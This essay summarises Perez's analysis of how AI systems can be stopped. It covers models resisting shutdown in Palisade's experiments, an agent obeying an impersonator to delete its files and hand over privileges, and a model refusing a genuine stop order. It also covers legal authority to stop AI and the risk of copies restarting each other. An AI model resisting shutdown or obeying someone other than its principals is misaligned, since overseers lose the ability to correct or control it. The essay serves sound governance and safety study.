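Models may not follow the code. Perez points out that in Palisade's shutdown experiments, most models resisted more when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. Perez therefore wants people to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter or disable.

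A model can also accept shutdown too readily. In one case Perez recounts, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. So a requirement to accept shutdown has to specify whose order counts and how the model can verify who gave it. If the check is too strict, the model may reject genuine orders, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it suspected that an attacker had stolen the shutdown code.

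### Who may order a stop?

Perez argues that stopping an AI depends as much on legal arrangements as on technical ones. The law has to specify what people are able to stop, who may stop it, what evidence they need and whose knowledge counts.

A US government order on June 12, 2026 tested most of these points. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. The government cited national security and ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the government had found only a narrow and already known way around the safeguards. By July 1 it had restored access, after training a filter to block that method.

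People disputed who should decide to switch the models off and on what evidence, but nobody doubted that Anthropic could do it. The government never published its order. The stop may also have been fast partly because most customers had had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5.

Aviation regulators have a better procedure. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It let planes already in the air finish their flights, and 20 months later it allowed the model to return to service, provided each aircraft first received specified corrections. But airlines had other planes to use, and the FAA acted only after two crashes. A regulator that waited for comparable failures in an AI-run national medicines system might never be able to act on what it learned.

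Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence. In Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent. Where someone could in principle have stopped it, people mostly lacked the legal authority in cases such as fraud, and the technical means in cases involving physical or autonomous systems. New legislation could grant the authority fairly quickly, but engineers would have to build the technical means before an emergency.

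### Stopping many systems

A stop order is simplest when one company runs one system. With AI agents, the developer, the business using the agent and the cloud provider can each stop part of the activity, but often none of them can stop all of it. However, a model's output has no effect until ordinary software carries it out, so people can cancel a password or cut a connection whatever the model produces. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and so without knowing which company to ask to switch them off. OpenAI traced the agents to its own test four days later.

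Suppose engineers have to stop copies of an agent at ten sites, and each attempt has an independent 95 percent chance of working. They have only about a 60 percent chance of stopping every copy, and one survivor might be able to restart the rest. Perez would require operators to make sure every such site can be shut down, and would give the government emergency power over the underlying infrastructure. A single order to a cloud provider could then stop many copies, but it could also cut off hospitals that use the same data centre.

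In a gradual disempowerment, there may be no single AI system to shut down. Suppose AI systems from twenty companies together run a country's farms, banks and transport. If a court shuts down one company's systems, the other nineteen companies take over its customers and people regain no control. If the court shuts down all twenty companies' systems on the same day, the shops run out of food.

A more useful court order would return the work to people one region at a time, starting where enough of them still knew how to do it. The court could wait a few months before moving on to the next region, and restore the AI systems if deliveries failed. Regions without experienced workers would need years of training first, and the AI systems would have to keep doing the work there until then.
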